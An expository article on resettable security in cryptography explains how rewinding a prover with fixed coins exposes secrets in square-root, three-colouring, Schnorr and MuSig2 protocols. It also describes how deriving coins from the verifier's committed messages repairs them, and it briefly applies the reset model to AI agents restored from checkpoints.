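# Resettable security: protecting protocols and AI agents that an adversary can rewind

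## What it means to rewind a party

Resettable security is the area of cryptography that studies protocols in which an adversary can return a party to an earlier state and run it again. This is called resetting, or rewinding, the party. The party forgets everything that happened after that state, but the adversary remembers it. The subject dates from *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* by Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali (2000), who asked whether a party can keep a secret while repeatedly proving something about it with the same random choices. Every protocol they knew of for such proofs failed under these conditions. Abdolmaleki, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Resettable Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge*, extend the question to proofs that consist of a single message.

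The usual example is a smart card, a plastic card with a small processor that identifies its holder to a door or a payment terminal. An ordinary card has no power supply and runs on current from the terminal. Cutting the current erases every trace of the session in progress, unless the card has rewritable, tamper-resistant memory that keeps its contents without power. When the current returns, the card restarts from its initial configuration, with the same secret key and the same string of random bits. Cryptographers call that string the random tape and its bits coins. An enemy who captures a card with secure hardware may be unable to read the key but, as Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues point out in *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks*, can still disconnect and reconnect the power to use the card from the same state repeatedly.

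Something close to this happened with the Mifare Classic, the contactless card behind London's Oyster tickets, which sold more than a billion units. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, Nohl, Evans and colleagues took apart its chip. The card's random numbers come from a 16-bit register that starts in the same state at every power-up and advances 106,000 times a second, running through all of its 65,535 values in about 0.6 seconds. Each "random" number therefore depends only on how long the card has had power. By controlling the timing of their reader, Nohl and colleagues got the same number from the card in every query. An attacker can predict the card's numbers as well as repeat them, which makes the card weaker than the party in the cryptographic model. That party cannot draw a new random tape, but the one it has is truly random and secret.

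### Proofs, secrets and simulators

In the protocols at issue, one party, the prover, tries to convince the other, the verifier, that a statement is true. The prover usually holds a witness, a secret that makes the statement easy to check. For example, the statement might be that 23 has a square root modulo 77, meaning that the square of some whole number leaves the remainder 23 when divided by 77. The number 10 is a witness, because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. Anyone can find a root by trial when the modulus is this small, but cryptographers assume that nobody can do so for a sufficiently large modulus without knowing its prime factors. A card can then identify itself by keeping the root inside and making the square public.

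The prover must show that it has the root without revealing it. In the protocol that Bellare and colleagues use as their example, the prover draws a random number, say 15, and sends the remainder when its square, 225, is divided by 77, which is 71. The verifier replies with a random challenge bit. If the bit is 0, the prover reveals 15. If it is 1, the prover multiplies 15 by its secret, 10, and sends the remainder of 150, which is 73. The verifier squares the number it receives and checks that the remainder is 71 for challenge 0, or the same as that of 71 × 23 for challenge 1. Here 73² and 71 × 23 both leave 16, so the verifier accepts. A prover without the root can prepare an answer to either challenge but not to both, so it fails half the time. Twenty repetitions reduce its chance of success to less than one in a million.

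A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers make "nothing" precise with a simulator, an efficient algorithm that receives the statement without the witness and produces a conversation that no efficient test can tell from a real one. The verifier could therefore have worked out alone anything it can work out from the real conversation. For the square-root proof, the simulator works backwards. It guesses that the challenge will be 1, picks an answer, say 9, and computes a first message to fit. That message is 37, because 37 × 23 and 9² both leave remainder 4. If the verifier sends 0 instead, the simulator discards the attempt, restarts the verifier and guesses again. It needs two attempts on average. Cryptographers were thus using rewinding in their proofs before anyone treated it as an attack. The simulator is allowed to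 rewind the verifier because it runs the verifier as a program on its own machine, whereas the older definitions did not let the verifier rewind the prover in a real conversation.

Two further tools recur in protocols that withstand resets. The first is a commitment, a message that fixes a value but hides it until the sender opens it, like a locked box whose key is sent later. Suppose Alice and Bob want to toss a coin by telephone. Alice commits to a random bit, Bob announces his own, and Alice then opens her commitment. The toss is heads if the bits match and tails if they differ. Bob has to choose his bit before he sees Alice's, and the commitment prevents Alice from changing hers after she hears his.

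A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without that key. It can behave like a table that lists every possible 128-bit message beside the results of 128 coin tosses. No device could store such a table, but the function needs only a short key. A new message gets an unpredictable string, and the same message always gets the same string. Canetti and colleagues use such functions to obtain many different random choices from one fixed tape.

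### The definition of resettable zero-knowledge

A prover's next message depends on four things: the statement x, which both parties see; the witness y; the random tape w; and the history, meaning the messages that have arrived so far in the session. Once the first three are fixed, chance plays no further part, and the prover becomes a deterministic strategy, a function from histories to messages:

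P(x, y, w; history) = the prover's next message.

On the card above, x is the number 23 with its modulus, y is 10, and w holds the bits from which the card computes 15. The function returns 71 when the history is empty, and it always returns 73 when the history is "challenge 1".

Canetti and colleagues define the attack as an experiment in three steps.

1. Draw a tape w uniformly at random, and keep it for the whole experiment.
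2. Let an adversary V\* play the verifier in as many sessions with P(x, y, w; ·) as it likes, up to some polynomial in the length of x. V\* may be any efficient randomised algorithm. Within a session the prover responds to the messages of that session alone, while V\* can use everything it has seen in earlier ones.
3. When V\* has had enough, let it output whatever it wants on the basis of what it saw.

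The prover is resettable zero-knowledge if, for every such V\*, there is an efficient simulator that, given only x, produces output that no efficient test can distinguish from V\*'s. The ordinary definition of zero-knowledge has the same requirement, but a V\* that can reset the prover is much harder to simulate.

Although the experiment only allows restarts from the beginning, V\* can use them to rewind the prover to any point. It repeats its old messages, receives the same answers because the tape has not changed, and then sends a different message wherever it chooses. In the model of Bellare and colleagues, the adversary can rewind directly, by submitting any opening part of a conversation and receiving the prover's next message. Trying many different second messages then amounts to resetting the prover to the moment it receives the second message.

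Canetti and colleagues proved that protocols meeting this definition exist for every statement in NP, the class of statements whose witnesses can be checked efficiently, provided that the discrete logarithm, a standard problem in number theory, is hard. It was far from obvious that any interesting protocol could meet the definition, because even ordinary zero-knowledge depends on the prover's coins. A prover that tosses none can be zero-knowledge only for statements that the verifier could have decided efficiently by itself. The square-root proof fails the definition because its simulator would have to answer both challenges for a single first message, and dividing one answer by the other gives the root.

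### Clones, interleaved sessions and shared tapes

For the adversary, resetting one prover a hundred times is equivalent to having a hundred copies of it. Each copy has the same x, y and w and computes its replies from its own session, so it has no information about the other copies or whether it has been copied. Similarly, a reset prover has no information about its earlier runs. Copying is often easier than resetting in practice, and an attacker who can duplicate a device's memory image has all the power the definition grants, even without resetting the device.

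An adversary with many clones can interleave sessions, leaving one half finished while it opens another and using what it learns in the second to choose its next message in the first. This gains it nothing over an adversary with a single card, who must finish or abandon each session before starting a new one. For any interleaving adversary V\*, Canetti and colleagues construct an adversary W\* that runs its sessions one after another and produces exactly the same distribution of outputs. Suppose V\* wants to send a third message in a session it left open. W\* starts a new session, replays the first two messages, gets the same two replies as before, sends the third message, and passes only the latest reply to V\*. It then abandons that session. If V\* holds s sessions with r exchanges each, W\* needs at most r × s sessions, so ten interleaved sessions of five exchanges become at most fifty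 consecutive ones. An analyst can therefore study the simpler, sequential attack and apply the conclusions to the interleaved one.

The argument depends on the fixed tape. If the prover drew new coins after each restart, replaying the same messages would usually produce different replies, and W\* could not return to the session that V\* wanted to continue.

The full definition by Canetti and colleagues takes a list of statements x₁, x₂, … with witnesses y₁, y₂, …, and an independent list of tapes w₁, w₂, …, and lets the adversary hold as many sessions as it likes with every combination of a statement and a tape. A prover on a network may also run many ordinary sessions at the same time, each with its own coins, while one adversary controls all the verifiers and schedules every message. A protocol that stays zero-knowledge under these conditions is called concurrent zero-knowledge. These conditions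 are a special case of the full definition, in which the adversary pairs each statement with its own tape and uses each pair only once. Every resettable zero-knowledge protocol is therefore also concurrent zero-knowledge. The converse does not hold, as Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) note in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*.

Allowing several statements on one random tape makes the adversary stronger, which Canetti and colleagues show with a deliberately flawed prover. If the binary form of the statement x has an even number of ones, the prover sends the beginning of its tape. If the number is odd, it waits for a message and reveals a secret if that message matches the beginning of its tape. The secret is safe when the tape is used for only one statement, because the adversary either receives a useless random string or has to guess one, which it has almost no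 chance of doing. When the same tape is used for one statement of each kind, the adversary can get the string from the even case and send it in the odd case to learn the secret. The example is contrived, but it proves that a security analysis for one statement does not automatically extend to a device that uses one tape for several. Barak and colleagues think additional independent tapes are unlikely to help the adversary, but they do not prove it.

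In the errata to their paper, whose first version dates from 1999, Canetti and colleagues add a condition missing from the original text, that the statements in the list must be distinct. Without it, they write, it seems that no protocol could meet the definition except in trivial cases. The square-root card shows why. Modulo 77, the number 23 has more than one square root, including 10 and 45. Suppose that two cards carry the same public number, 23, and the same tape, but one holds 10 and the other 45. Both open with 71. To challenge 1, the first replies 73 and the second 59, and both replies are correct. An adversary who compares the replies learns that the cards hold different secrets. If the replies had matched, the adversary would have learned that the secrets were the same. A simulator that receives only the number 23, twice, has no way to determine whether the replies should match.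 Barak and colleagues add that all the resettable protocols known in 2001, including their own, fail if the list may contain repeats. For a manufacturer, this means that the guarantee does not cover two devices that share a tape and a public statement but hold different secrets.

Some obstacles remain even if a party never reuses its coins with a new input. Kiyoshima (2024) found in *Resettable Statistical Zero-Knowledge for NP* that resettable commitments remain impossible in this milder setting if they must hide their contents even from an opponent with unlimited computing power.

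### Specifying a reset

Each of these results depends on the details of the reset, and a system may be safe against one kind but defenceless against another. Anyone analysing a system should therefore first specify which state is restored, whether the party reuses its random coins or gets fresh ones, which points it can be rewound to, who triggers the reset, how often, and whether one side or both can be reset.

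In the definition, a reset restores the prover's entire state, including its tape. Resetting a real device often restores less. For example, a card with a little tamper-proof memory that survives a power cut could keep a counter there, which would continue to rise even as everything else was reset. The specification should therefore name the parts that a reset does not restore and any inputs that may change between runs. Some parties have no state to restore. Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues observe in *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions* that a stateless protocol that is secure when run many times is also secure under resets.

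The definition of 2000 describes a same-coins reset, after which the party reuses its random tape. After a fresh-coins reset, it draws new random bits. In *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner study a fresh-coins reset that they call state restoration. A cheating prover may return the verifier to any earlier state, and the verifier continues from there with new randomness. The two kinds of reset help a cheating prover in different ways. Suppose a prover who does not know the root faces twenty rounds of the square-root proof. With fresh coins, it guesses each challenge, and after a wrong guess it restores the verifier to the start of that round and tries again. This takes two attempts per round on average, or about forty in total, instead of the million or so it would need without resets. With the same coins, if the verifier simply reads its challenges off the tape, the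 prover can see the challenge, reset the verifier and prepare for the same bit. Ben-Sasson and colleagues therefore call the two notions incomparable. They also limit the number of rounds the prover may play, since a prover with unlimited restorations would eventually succeed.

The effect of fresh coins also depends on the point of return, because they protect only the choices a party makes after that point. If the adversary can only restart the square-root card from the beginning, the card uses new coins to pick a new random number, and the second run is an ordinary session. If the adversary can instead return the card to the moment after it sent 71, the number 15 is part of the restored memory, and the card will use it to answer both challenges, however good its new randomness is.

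How a reset is triggered determines what an adversary needs. In the zero-knowledge setting, the verifier itself resets the prover. Bellare and colleagues describe one adversary who holds the card and another who crashes a device so that it resumes from an older state. They also distinguish a weaker adversary, who must finish with the card before trying to impersonate its holder, from a stronger one, who can keep resetting the card during the attempt. The definition permits any polynomial number of resets, and some researchers have studied protocols that are secure only under a bounded number. A bound helps only if it is lower than the number of resets an attack needs, and an attack on the square-root card needs only one.

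An attacker may be able to reset either the prover or the verifier. Barak and colleagues studied a cheating prover that resets the verifier to make it accept a false statement. In the most demanding case, both parties can be reset, and the protocol must protect the prover's secret while also preventing the verifier from accepting false statements. Bellare and colleagues leave verifier resets out of their definition because they see no practical need to cover them. That is reasonable for a terminal inside a bank, but less so when the verifier is a cheap device in the attacker's hands.

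For the square-root card, the completed specification looks as follows, beside the one implicit in the definition.

| Question | Definition of 2000 | Square-root smart card |
|---|---|---|
| Which state returns? | The prover's whole state | Working memory and tape; the terminal's records stay as they are |
| Same or fresh coins? | Same | Same, if the tape is built in or the generator restarts from a constant |
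| To which points? | The start and, by replay, any later message | The start and, by replay, the moment before the challenge |
| Who triggers it? | The verifier | Anyone who controls the card's power, including a dishonest terminal |
| How often? | Any polynomial number of times | As often as the attacker can switch the power off and on |
| One side or both? | The prover only | The card only, if the terminal keeps its state reliably |

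The card matches every line of the definition, so its maker needs resettable zero-knowledge, which the square-root proof lacks. Changing a single entry can change this conclusion. For example, if a card has a sound physical source of randomness and an attacker can restart it only from the beginning, the same-coins model does not apply, and ordinary zero-knowledge over repeated sessions may be enough.

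The same questions arise for an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools. *Safe to Resume* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agent systems that can return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the model calls that followed it, or start several copies from one snapshot. The coins are then often fresh. For example, *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which a restored agent generates a new reference number for a transfer it has already made, and the bank accepts the retry as a new transaction.

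## Breaking a protocol by rewinding the prover

An adversary who can reset a prover can get two answers that depend on the same random choice. In many protocols, two such answers are enough to compute the prover's secret. The attack has five steps.

1. Run the prover until it has fixed its random choice and sent a message that depends on it.
2. Send a challenge and record the answer.
3. Reset the prover to the moment before the challenge, or restart it and repeat the same messages up to that moment.
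4. Send a different challenge and record the answer.
5. Combine the answers so that the random choice cancels out.

The adversary can check that the reset worked by comparing the message the prover sends before the challenge in each run. When the numbers are realistically large, a repeated message means the prover is almost certainly using the same coins.

### Recovering the square root

Take the square-root card from the previous section, with modulus N = 77, secret s = 10 and public number u = 23. The card picks a random number r and sends y, the remainder when r² is divided by N. It then answers challenge 0 with r and challenge 1 with the remainder when r × s is divided by N.

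Suppose the card draws r = 6 and sends y = 36. The adversary, playing the terminal, sends challenge 0, and the card answers 6, which is correct because 6² = 36. The adversary resets the card, receives 36 again and sends challenge 1. The card answers 6 × 10 = 60, which is also correct because 60² = 3,600 and 36 × 23 = 828 both leave remainder 58.

The adversary now divides 60 by 6. Modulo 77, dividing by 6 means multiplying by 13, because 6 × 13 = 78 leaves remainder 1. The product 60 × 13 = 780 leaves remainder 10, which is the secret.

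The division works for any pair of correct answers to the same y, however the card computed them. If z₀ is the answer to challenge 0 and z₁ is the answer to challenge 1, the terminal checks that z₀² = y and z₁² = y × u modulo N. Therefore (z₁/z₀)² = u modulo N, so the quotient is a square root of the public number u.

Either answer alone would have been harmless. The 6 is just a random number. The 60 depends on the secret but does not identify it, because a card that held 45, another square root of 23, and had drawn 27 would also have sent 36 and answered 60. In an ordinary second session, the card would draw a new number, and the new answer would be just as ambiguous. The adversary learns the secret only by getting both answers for the same r.

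A larger modulus does not help, because the adversary still needs only two runs and one division, however hard the modulus is to factor. Extra rounds do not help either, since the adversary only has to attack one of them. It can then return the card and still impersonate the owner for as long as the terminals accept the public number 23.

### Colourings and discrete logarithms

Cryptography Engineering's *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2017) describes the three-colouring proof of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson for general readers. The secret in this proof is larger, and the adversary collects it piece by piece. The public statement concerns a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. The prover knows how to colour each vertex with one of three colours so that no edge connects two vertices of the same colour. Any statement in NP can be translated into a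 statement about such a colouring, so a zero-knowledge proof for colourings works for every statement in NP.

In each round the prover shuffles the three colours at random, for example by turning every red vertex green, and commits to the colour of each vertex separately. The verifier picks an edge, the prover opens the commitments at its two ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. Because the prover shuffles again before the next round, the verifier sees only two different colours in random order in each round.

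After a same-coins reset, the prover shuffles the colours the same way as before, so colours from different runs belong to one colouring. Take a ring of five vertices, A to E. In the first run the adversary asks for the edge between A and B and sees red and blue. After a reset it asks for C and D and again sees red and blue. After another reset it asks for D and E and learns that E is green, which completes the colouring. Three ordinary rounds would also show it three pairs of colours, but the prover would reshuffle each time, so red in one round would be unrelated to red in the next.

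Canetti and colleagues note that the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of vertices. Each run can open at least one new vertex, so a graph with a thousand vertices takes at most a thousand runs. The adversary sees shuffled colours, but swapping colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid one, so it still gets a complete witness. Even an honest verifier that picks edges at random will eventually see every vertex. So if a device restarts from the same tape each time it is switched on, the logs of honest terminals may end up containing its secret.

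The Schnorr identification protocol, which Claus-Peter Schnorr invented in the 1980s, underlies many modern signature schemes. Its public parameters are a prime p and a number g whose powers modulo p repeat with a prime period q. The prover's secret key is a number a, and its public key is A = gᵃ mod p. Recovering a from A is the discrete logarithm problem. A session consists of three messages:

- The prover draws a random k and sends gᵏ mod p.
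- The verifier sends a random challenge c.
- The prover answers with z = k + c·a mod q.

The verifier accepts if g^z equals gᵏ · A^c modulo p. The random k hides the product c·a in the answer. An adversary who resets the prover after its first message gets two answers with the same k:

z₁ = k + c₁·a mod q
z₂ = k + c₂·a mod q

Subtracting one equation from the other removes k, and dividing by the difference of the challenges gives the key:

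a = (z₁ − z₂) / (c₁ − c₂) mod q.

For example, let p = 23, q = 11, g = 2, a = 7 and k = 4. The prover answers challenge 3 with 3 and challenge 5 with 6. The adversary computes (6 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 3/2 modulo 11. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, so the result is 3 × 6 = 18, which reduces to 7, the value of a.

The same formula appears in *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a current draft specification for the Internet Research Task Force that covers Schnorr's protocol and its relatives. The draft uses challenges drawn from more than 2²⁵⁰ values, so a cheating prover has practically no chance even in a single round. However many values there are, an adversary who can reset the prover still needs only two answers. Orrù and Yun treat the prover's stored k as single-use, and advise implementers to delete it promptly and guard against its reuse. Deletion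 prevents a program from using k twice by mistake, but someone who saved a snapshot of the machine before the deletion can still bring k back by restoring the snapshot.

### The extractor as an attack

These attacks all succeed because of the way cryptographers define knowledge. Proving a fact can be different from proving that one knows something. For example, Cryptography Engineering points out that one may be able to prove a number is composite without knowing its factors. The identification protocols above are proofs of knowledge, meant to show that the card has the secret. Since nobody can look inside a program and see what it "knows", the definition uses another algorithm, the extractor, which exchanges messages with the prover and may reset it. A protocol is a proof of knowledge if an efficient extractor can obtain the secret from any prover that convinces the verifier often enough.

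For the square-root proof, the extractor uses the same procedure as the attack with N = 77. A prover that can answer only one of the two challenges for each first message convinces the verifier half the time, so a prover that succeeds more often can answer both challenges for at least some first messages. The extractor resets the prover until it has answers to both challenges for the same first message, then divides one answer by the other to get the square root. An honest card always answers, so two runs are enough.

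The extractor was supposed to exist only in proofs. It could have powers that no real verifier had, so a protocol could be both a proof of knowledge and zero-knowledge. Bellare and colleagues observed that a reset attack gives a real adversary the same powers, so it can run the extractor and get the secret. The argument covers every identification protocol that relies on a proof of knowledge in this sense, which in 2001 included most of the efficient ones for smart cards. An analyst does not have to invent an attack for a new protocol if its designers have published a proof that it is a proof of knowledge, because the extractor in that proof can be used as the attack.

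Canetti and colleagues go further and conclude that a proof of knowledge can be resettable zero-knowledge only if the witness was never hard to find. Suppose a protocol had both properties. A verifier that can reset the prover could run the extractor and output the witness. The simulator's output must be indistinguishable from the verifier's, and a witness can be checked efficiently, so the simulator must output a valid witness too. Anyone can run the simulator, so anyone could find the witness without the prover's help.

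This conclusion assumes that the extractor can only send messages to the prover and reset it. Barak and colleagues consider a looser definition, in which the extractor also receives the prover's program. It then knows more than a thief who can reset a sealed card but cannot read its contents. Under this definition, they construct protocols that are both resettable zero-knowledge and convincing evidence of knowledge, assuming that there are hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. They expect the looser definition to be enough for all practical uses. However, the protocols in this section were designed with the simpler kind of extractor, and changing the definition does not protect them.

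### Why a prover without coins is no cure

Removing the coins altogether, so that none can be repeated, makes the square-root card easier to attack because the adversary no longer needs to reset it. A card with r = 6 built in sends 36 in every session, so the adversary can send challenge 0 in one session and challenge 1 in the next and get the same two answers as before.

Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that no cleverer design can avoid the problem. If a proof with a deterministic prover is zero-knowledge, anyone can use its simulator to decide whether the statement is true without the prover's help:

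1. Toss the honest verifier's coins and keep them hidden from the simulator. Since the prover tosses none, these coins and the statement determine the whole conversation.
2. Run the simulator to get the prover's first message, and use the coins to compute the honest verifier's reply.
3. Run the simulator again, for a verifier that has this reply written down in advance and sends it. The prover's first message is the same as before, and the simulator now supplies the second.
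4. Continue in this way to the end of the conversation, and check whether the honest verifier would accept.

If the statement is true, the verifier accepts, as it would with the real prover. If the statement is false, the simulator is like a cheating prover who cannot see the verifier's coins, so the verifier almost certainly rejects. The procedure is efficient, so the problem of deciding such statements is in BPP, the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can decide with a small chance of error.

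With a randomised prover, the procedure fails at the third step. The simulator's second run would usually begin with a different first message, and the prepared reply would no longer match it. For the same reason, resettable zero-knowledge is not ruled out. The prover there is deterministic once its tape is fixed, but the tape is random and secret, so the simulator can act as if each run had a different tape.

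The theorem assumes that the verifier may bring any amount of outside information to the conversation, such as the prepared replies in the third step. Bitansky and Choudhuri, in *Characterizing Deterministic-Prover Zero Knowledge*, show that the theorem needs this assumption. If the designer can limit that information in advance, a deterministic prover can be zero-knowledge for every statement in NP. This result relies on strong assumptions about program obfuscation, and it protects only against cheating provers with limited computing power. It is also hard to apply to a card, because the card's maker can't limit what an attacker has stored.

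A deterministic card can identify itself safely if the protocol doesn't have to be zero-knowledge. In one protocol by Bellare and colleagues, the terminal encrypts a random number with the card's public key, and the card decrypts it and sends it back. The card tosses no coins, so resetting it gives an adversary only what it could get by asking again. The protocol is secure against an adversary who finishes with the card before trying to impersonate it, provided that the encryption stays secure even when the adversary can have other messages decrypted. It is not zero-knowledge, because an adversary who has intercepted someone else's encrypted number can have the card decrypt it. The identification key should therefore not be used to protect anything else.

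### How fresh coins stop the attack

Suppose the square-root card draws a new number after every reset. A reset then gives the adversary only a second ordinary session. In the first run the card draws 6, sends 36 and answers challenge 0 with 6. After the reset it draws 12, sends 67, the remainder of 12² = 144, and answers challenge 1 with 43, the remainder of 120. The adversary divides 43 by 6 and gets 20, but 20² leaves remainder 15, so 20 is not a square root of the public number, 23. The division fails because the two random numbers don't cancel out. In Schnorr's protocol the adversary would have two equations with three unknowns, the key and two different values of k. In the three-colouring proof it would see colours from unrelated shuffles.

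New coins don't help if the adversary rewinds the card to just after it sent y, because r is already in memory. Even without a reset, a faulty random number generator that produces the same k in two sessions exposes the Schnorr key. Signature schemes of the same family have failed in this way.

### A test for vulnerable steps

A step of a protocol may be open to this attack if a party that an adversary might reset makes a random choice before the other side makes a choice that it could change after a reset. In the square-root proof, the card draws r before the terminal picks its bit. In the three-colouring proof, the prover shuffles the colours before the verifier chooses an edge, and in Schnorr's protocol the prover picks k before the verifier picks c. Canetti and colleagues call such choices by the verifier "crucial steps". For each one, the designer has to work out what an adversary could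 compute from two replies that use the same random choice. Sometimes this is nothing of value, but the designer has to show that.

In a same-coins reset, any value that the party reads directly from its tape counts as chosen before the first message, even if the program reads it much later. This matters in Goldreich and Kahan's version of the three-colouring proof, in which the verifier commits to its edges before the prover commits to its colours. Within a single run, this order stops the verifier from changing its edges after it sees the prover's commitments. But the verifier can restart the prover and commit to different edges, and the prover will take the same shuffle from its tape. To prevent this, the prover has to derive its shuffle from the verifier's commitment.

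The test also applies to protocols that are not zero-knowledge proofs. MuSig2 lets several people who jointly control a bitcoin account produce a single Schnorr signature. Each signer first draws a secret random value, called a nonce, and sends the others a public value computed from it. When a signer has everyone's public values and the message, it computes its partial signature. Others can therefore change their public values, and in some applications the message, after the signer has drawn its nonce, so the answer to the test is yes. The specification, *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures* (Nick, Ruffing and Jin, 2022), warns that anyone who sees two partial signatures made with the same secret nonce can extract the signing key. It suggests overwriting the nonce with zeros as soon as the signing program has read it, but this again does not protect a signer restored from an older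 snapshot.

Computing the nonce from the signer's key and the message works for a person who signs alone, but not in MuSig2. Blockstream's *MuSig-DN* explains that a lone signer gets a different nonce for each different message, even on a virtual machine that an attacker rewinds. In MuSig2, a dishonest co-signer could start two sessions for the same message and send a different public value in each. The victim would compute the same nonce both times, but the challenge in the signature would change because it depends on everyone's public values. The co-signer would then have two answers computed with the same nonce, just as if it had reset the victim.

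Nick and colleagues do allow one signer in each group to work without stored state. That signer waits until it has the message and every other signer's public values, then computes its nonce and signs in a single step. Once its nonce is fixed, the other signers have no choices left to make, so the answer to the test is no, and this signer may even derive its nonce deterministically. Only one signer in the group can do this, because two signers who each waited for the other's public values would wait forever.

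## Deriving the prover's randomness from the verifier's messages

The attacks in the previous section need the prover to answer two different challenges using the same random choice. Canetti and colleagues prevent this by having the verifier fix its challenges first and making the prover's random choices depend on them. A session of the repaired protocol has four steps.

1. The verifier commits to its challenges.
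2. The prover applies a secret pseudorandom function to the commitment, uses the output as its coins, and sends the first message of the original proof.
3. The verifier opens its commitment.
4. The prover checks the opening. If it is valid, the prover answers the challenges, and otherwise it stops.

The pseudorandom function's key is on the prover's random tape, so it is the same after every reset. If the adversary resends an earlier commitment, the prover computes the same coins and sends the same first message. The adversary can only open the commitment to the same challenges, so it gets the same answers and ends up with a copy of a conversation it already had. If the adversary sends a different commitment, the function returns coins that look unrelated to the earlier ones, and the adversary learns no more than it would from an ordinary second session.

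### The square-root card with derived coins

Suppose the card with N = 77, secret 10 and public number 23 uses this method. The adversary, playing the terminal, sends A, a commitment to challenge 0. The card derives r = 6 from A and sends 36. The adversary opens A, and the card answers 6.

The adversary resets the card and wants the answer to challenge 1 for the same r, which would be 60. It can make the card derive 6 again by sending A, but A can only be opened to 0. It therefore sends commitment B, which contains challenge 1. The card derives r = 15 from B, sends 71, and answers with 73, the remainder of 15 × 10 = 150. Both answers are correct, but dividing 73 by 6 gives the adversary 25. The square of 25 leaves remainder 9, not 23, so the attack fails.

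The repair depends on both properties of the commitment. If the adversary could open A as 0 in one session and as 1 in another, it would get the responses 6 and 60 and could compute the secret as before. If a prover could see the challenge inside A, it could choose a first message to match that challenge and convince the terminal without knowing a root.

Bellare and colleagues apply the same method to a family of three-message identification protocols, in which the card sends a first message, receives a challenge and sends an answer. They use a trapdoor commitment, which anyone who knows a secret, the trapdoor, can open to any value. For everyone else, the commitment is as binding as an ordinary one.

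A small example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat with period 11. The trapdoor is z = 3, and the public value is h = 2³ = 8. To commit to a number c, the sender draws a random R and sends the remainder when 2ᶜ × 8ᴿ is divided by 23. With c = 3 and R = 4, the product is 2¹⁵, and the remainder is 16. Someone who knows z can also open 16 as c = 5 with R = 7, because the exponents 3 + 3 × 4 = 15 and 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 both leave 4 when divided by 11. Without z, finding a second opening is as hard as computing a discrete logarithm.

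The trapdoor has no role in a real session. Bellare and colleagues need it to prove that anyone who can impersonate the card's owner in the new protocol could also do so in the old one. In the old protocol, the terminal reveals its challenge after receiving the first message, but an impersonator in the new protocol expects a commitment before that. The algorithm in the proof therefore commits to a dummy value and passes the impersonator's first message to an old-style terminal. When it receives the challenge, it uses the trapdoor to open the dummy commitment to match. The result is a bound on the impersonator's chance of success:

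Adv(new protocol, with resets) ≤ q × Adv(pseudorandom function) + Adv(commitment) + Adv(old protocol, without resets).

Each "Adv" is the probability or advantage with which an adversary breaks the item in brackets, and q is the number of messages the adversary requests from the card. The commitment's public value is part of the card's public key, so whoever generates the keys could keep the trapdoor. A terminal with the trapdoor could open one commitment in two ways and repeat the original attack. The card's maker should therefore delete the trapdoor as soon as the keys exist.

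### Why the pseudorandom function is not enough

In the standard three-colouring proof, the prover shuffles its colours and commits to them before it receives any message from the verifier. A pseudorandom function would have only the graph as its input, so it would return the same shuffle in every run. The adversary can still ask for a different edge after each reset and assemble the colouring. Applying the function to the verifier's chosen edge does not help, because the prover has already committed to its colours by then.

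The verifier's first message has to come before the prover's and also fix the verifier's later choices. In some commitment schemes, the receiver, here the verifier, begins by sending a random string. If the prover uses such a scheme for its colours, it can derive the shuffle from that string. But the adversary can send the same string in every run, so that the prover repeats the same shuffle, and then pick a different edge each time.

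Goldreich and Kahan's version of the proof meets this condition. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, it works as follows:

- The verifier commits to n × m randomly chosen edges.
- The prover shuffles its colours n × m times and commits to the colour of every vertex in each shuffle.
- The verifier opens its commitments and reveals the edges.
- If the openings are valid, the prover reveals the two colours at the ends of one edge in each shuffle.
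- The verifier accepts if the two colours always differ.

For the ring of five vertices from the previous section, the verifier commits to 25 edges. The prover commits to 125 colours and later reveals 50 of them. A prover who lacks a valid colouring has at least one bad edge in every shuffle. The chance that the verifier misses all of them is at most (4/5)²⁵, or about 0.4%. In general it is at most about e⁻ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as the graph grows.

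Canetti and colleagues keep this protocol but have the prover derive all its shuffles, and the randomness in its commitments, from the verifier's commitment. That commitment has to hide the edges even from a prover with unlimited computing power, which requires the prover to send a short message first. The verifier has not yet committed when the prover sends this message, the first of five, so the prover has to take the randomness for it directly from its tape. After a reset, the prover sends the same message again. This is harmless because the message's only purpose is to stop the verifier from opening a commitment in two ways, and it still does so when the verifier uses it for several commitments.

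### The determining message

The same repair works for any protocol in which the verifier's first message determines every message the verifier can validly send later. After sending this "determining message", the verifier can only send those messages or make the prover stop.

The exact definition by Canetti and colleagues divides each verifier message after the first into a main part and an authenticator. When the verifier opens a commitment, the value is the main part and the information that proves the opening valid is the authenticator. The authenticator may vary, but the prover may use it only to decide whether to continue. If the prover continues, its reply must depend on the main parts alone. The definition also requires that no efficient algorithm can find two different main parts, each with a valid authenticator, for the same step after the same first message, except with negligible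 probability. This must hold even if the algorithm can rewind the verifier.

A prover of this kind splits its tape into two pieces, r₁ and the key of a pseudorandom function f. It uses r₁ for any message it has to send before the determining message. When it receives the determining message m for the statement x, it computes

r₂ = f(x, r₁, m)

and uses r₂ as its random tape for the rest of the session. Because x is part of the input, a device that proves several statements with one tape gets different coins for each of them.

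Canetti and colleagues prove that resetting this new prover gives an adversary practically nothing that it could not get from many simultaneous sessions with the original prover, which draws fresh coins each time. Their proof first replaces f with a truly random function, a change that no efficient adversary can notice. It then turns any resetting adversary V\* into an adversary W\* that does not reset anyone. W\* runs V\* as a program and answers its messages with the help of a table:

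- When V\* sends a new determining message, W\* forwards it to a new session with the original prover and records the reply.
- When V\* repeats a determining message, W\* copies the reply from the table.
- When V\* continues with a valid message, W\* forwards it if that step is new for this determining message. Otherwise it copies the recorded reply.
- When V\* sends an invalid message, W\* tells V\* that the prover has stopped, but it does not forward the message.

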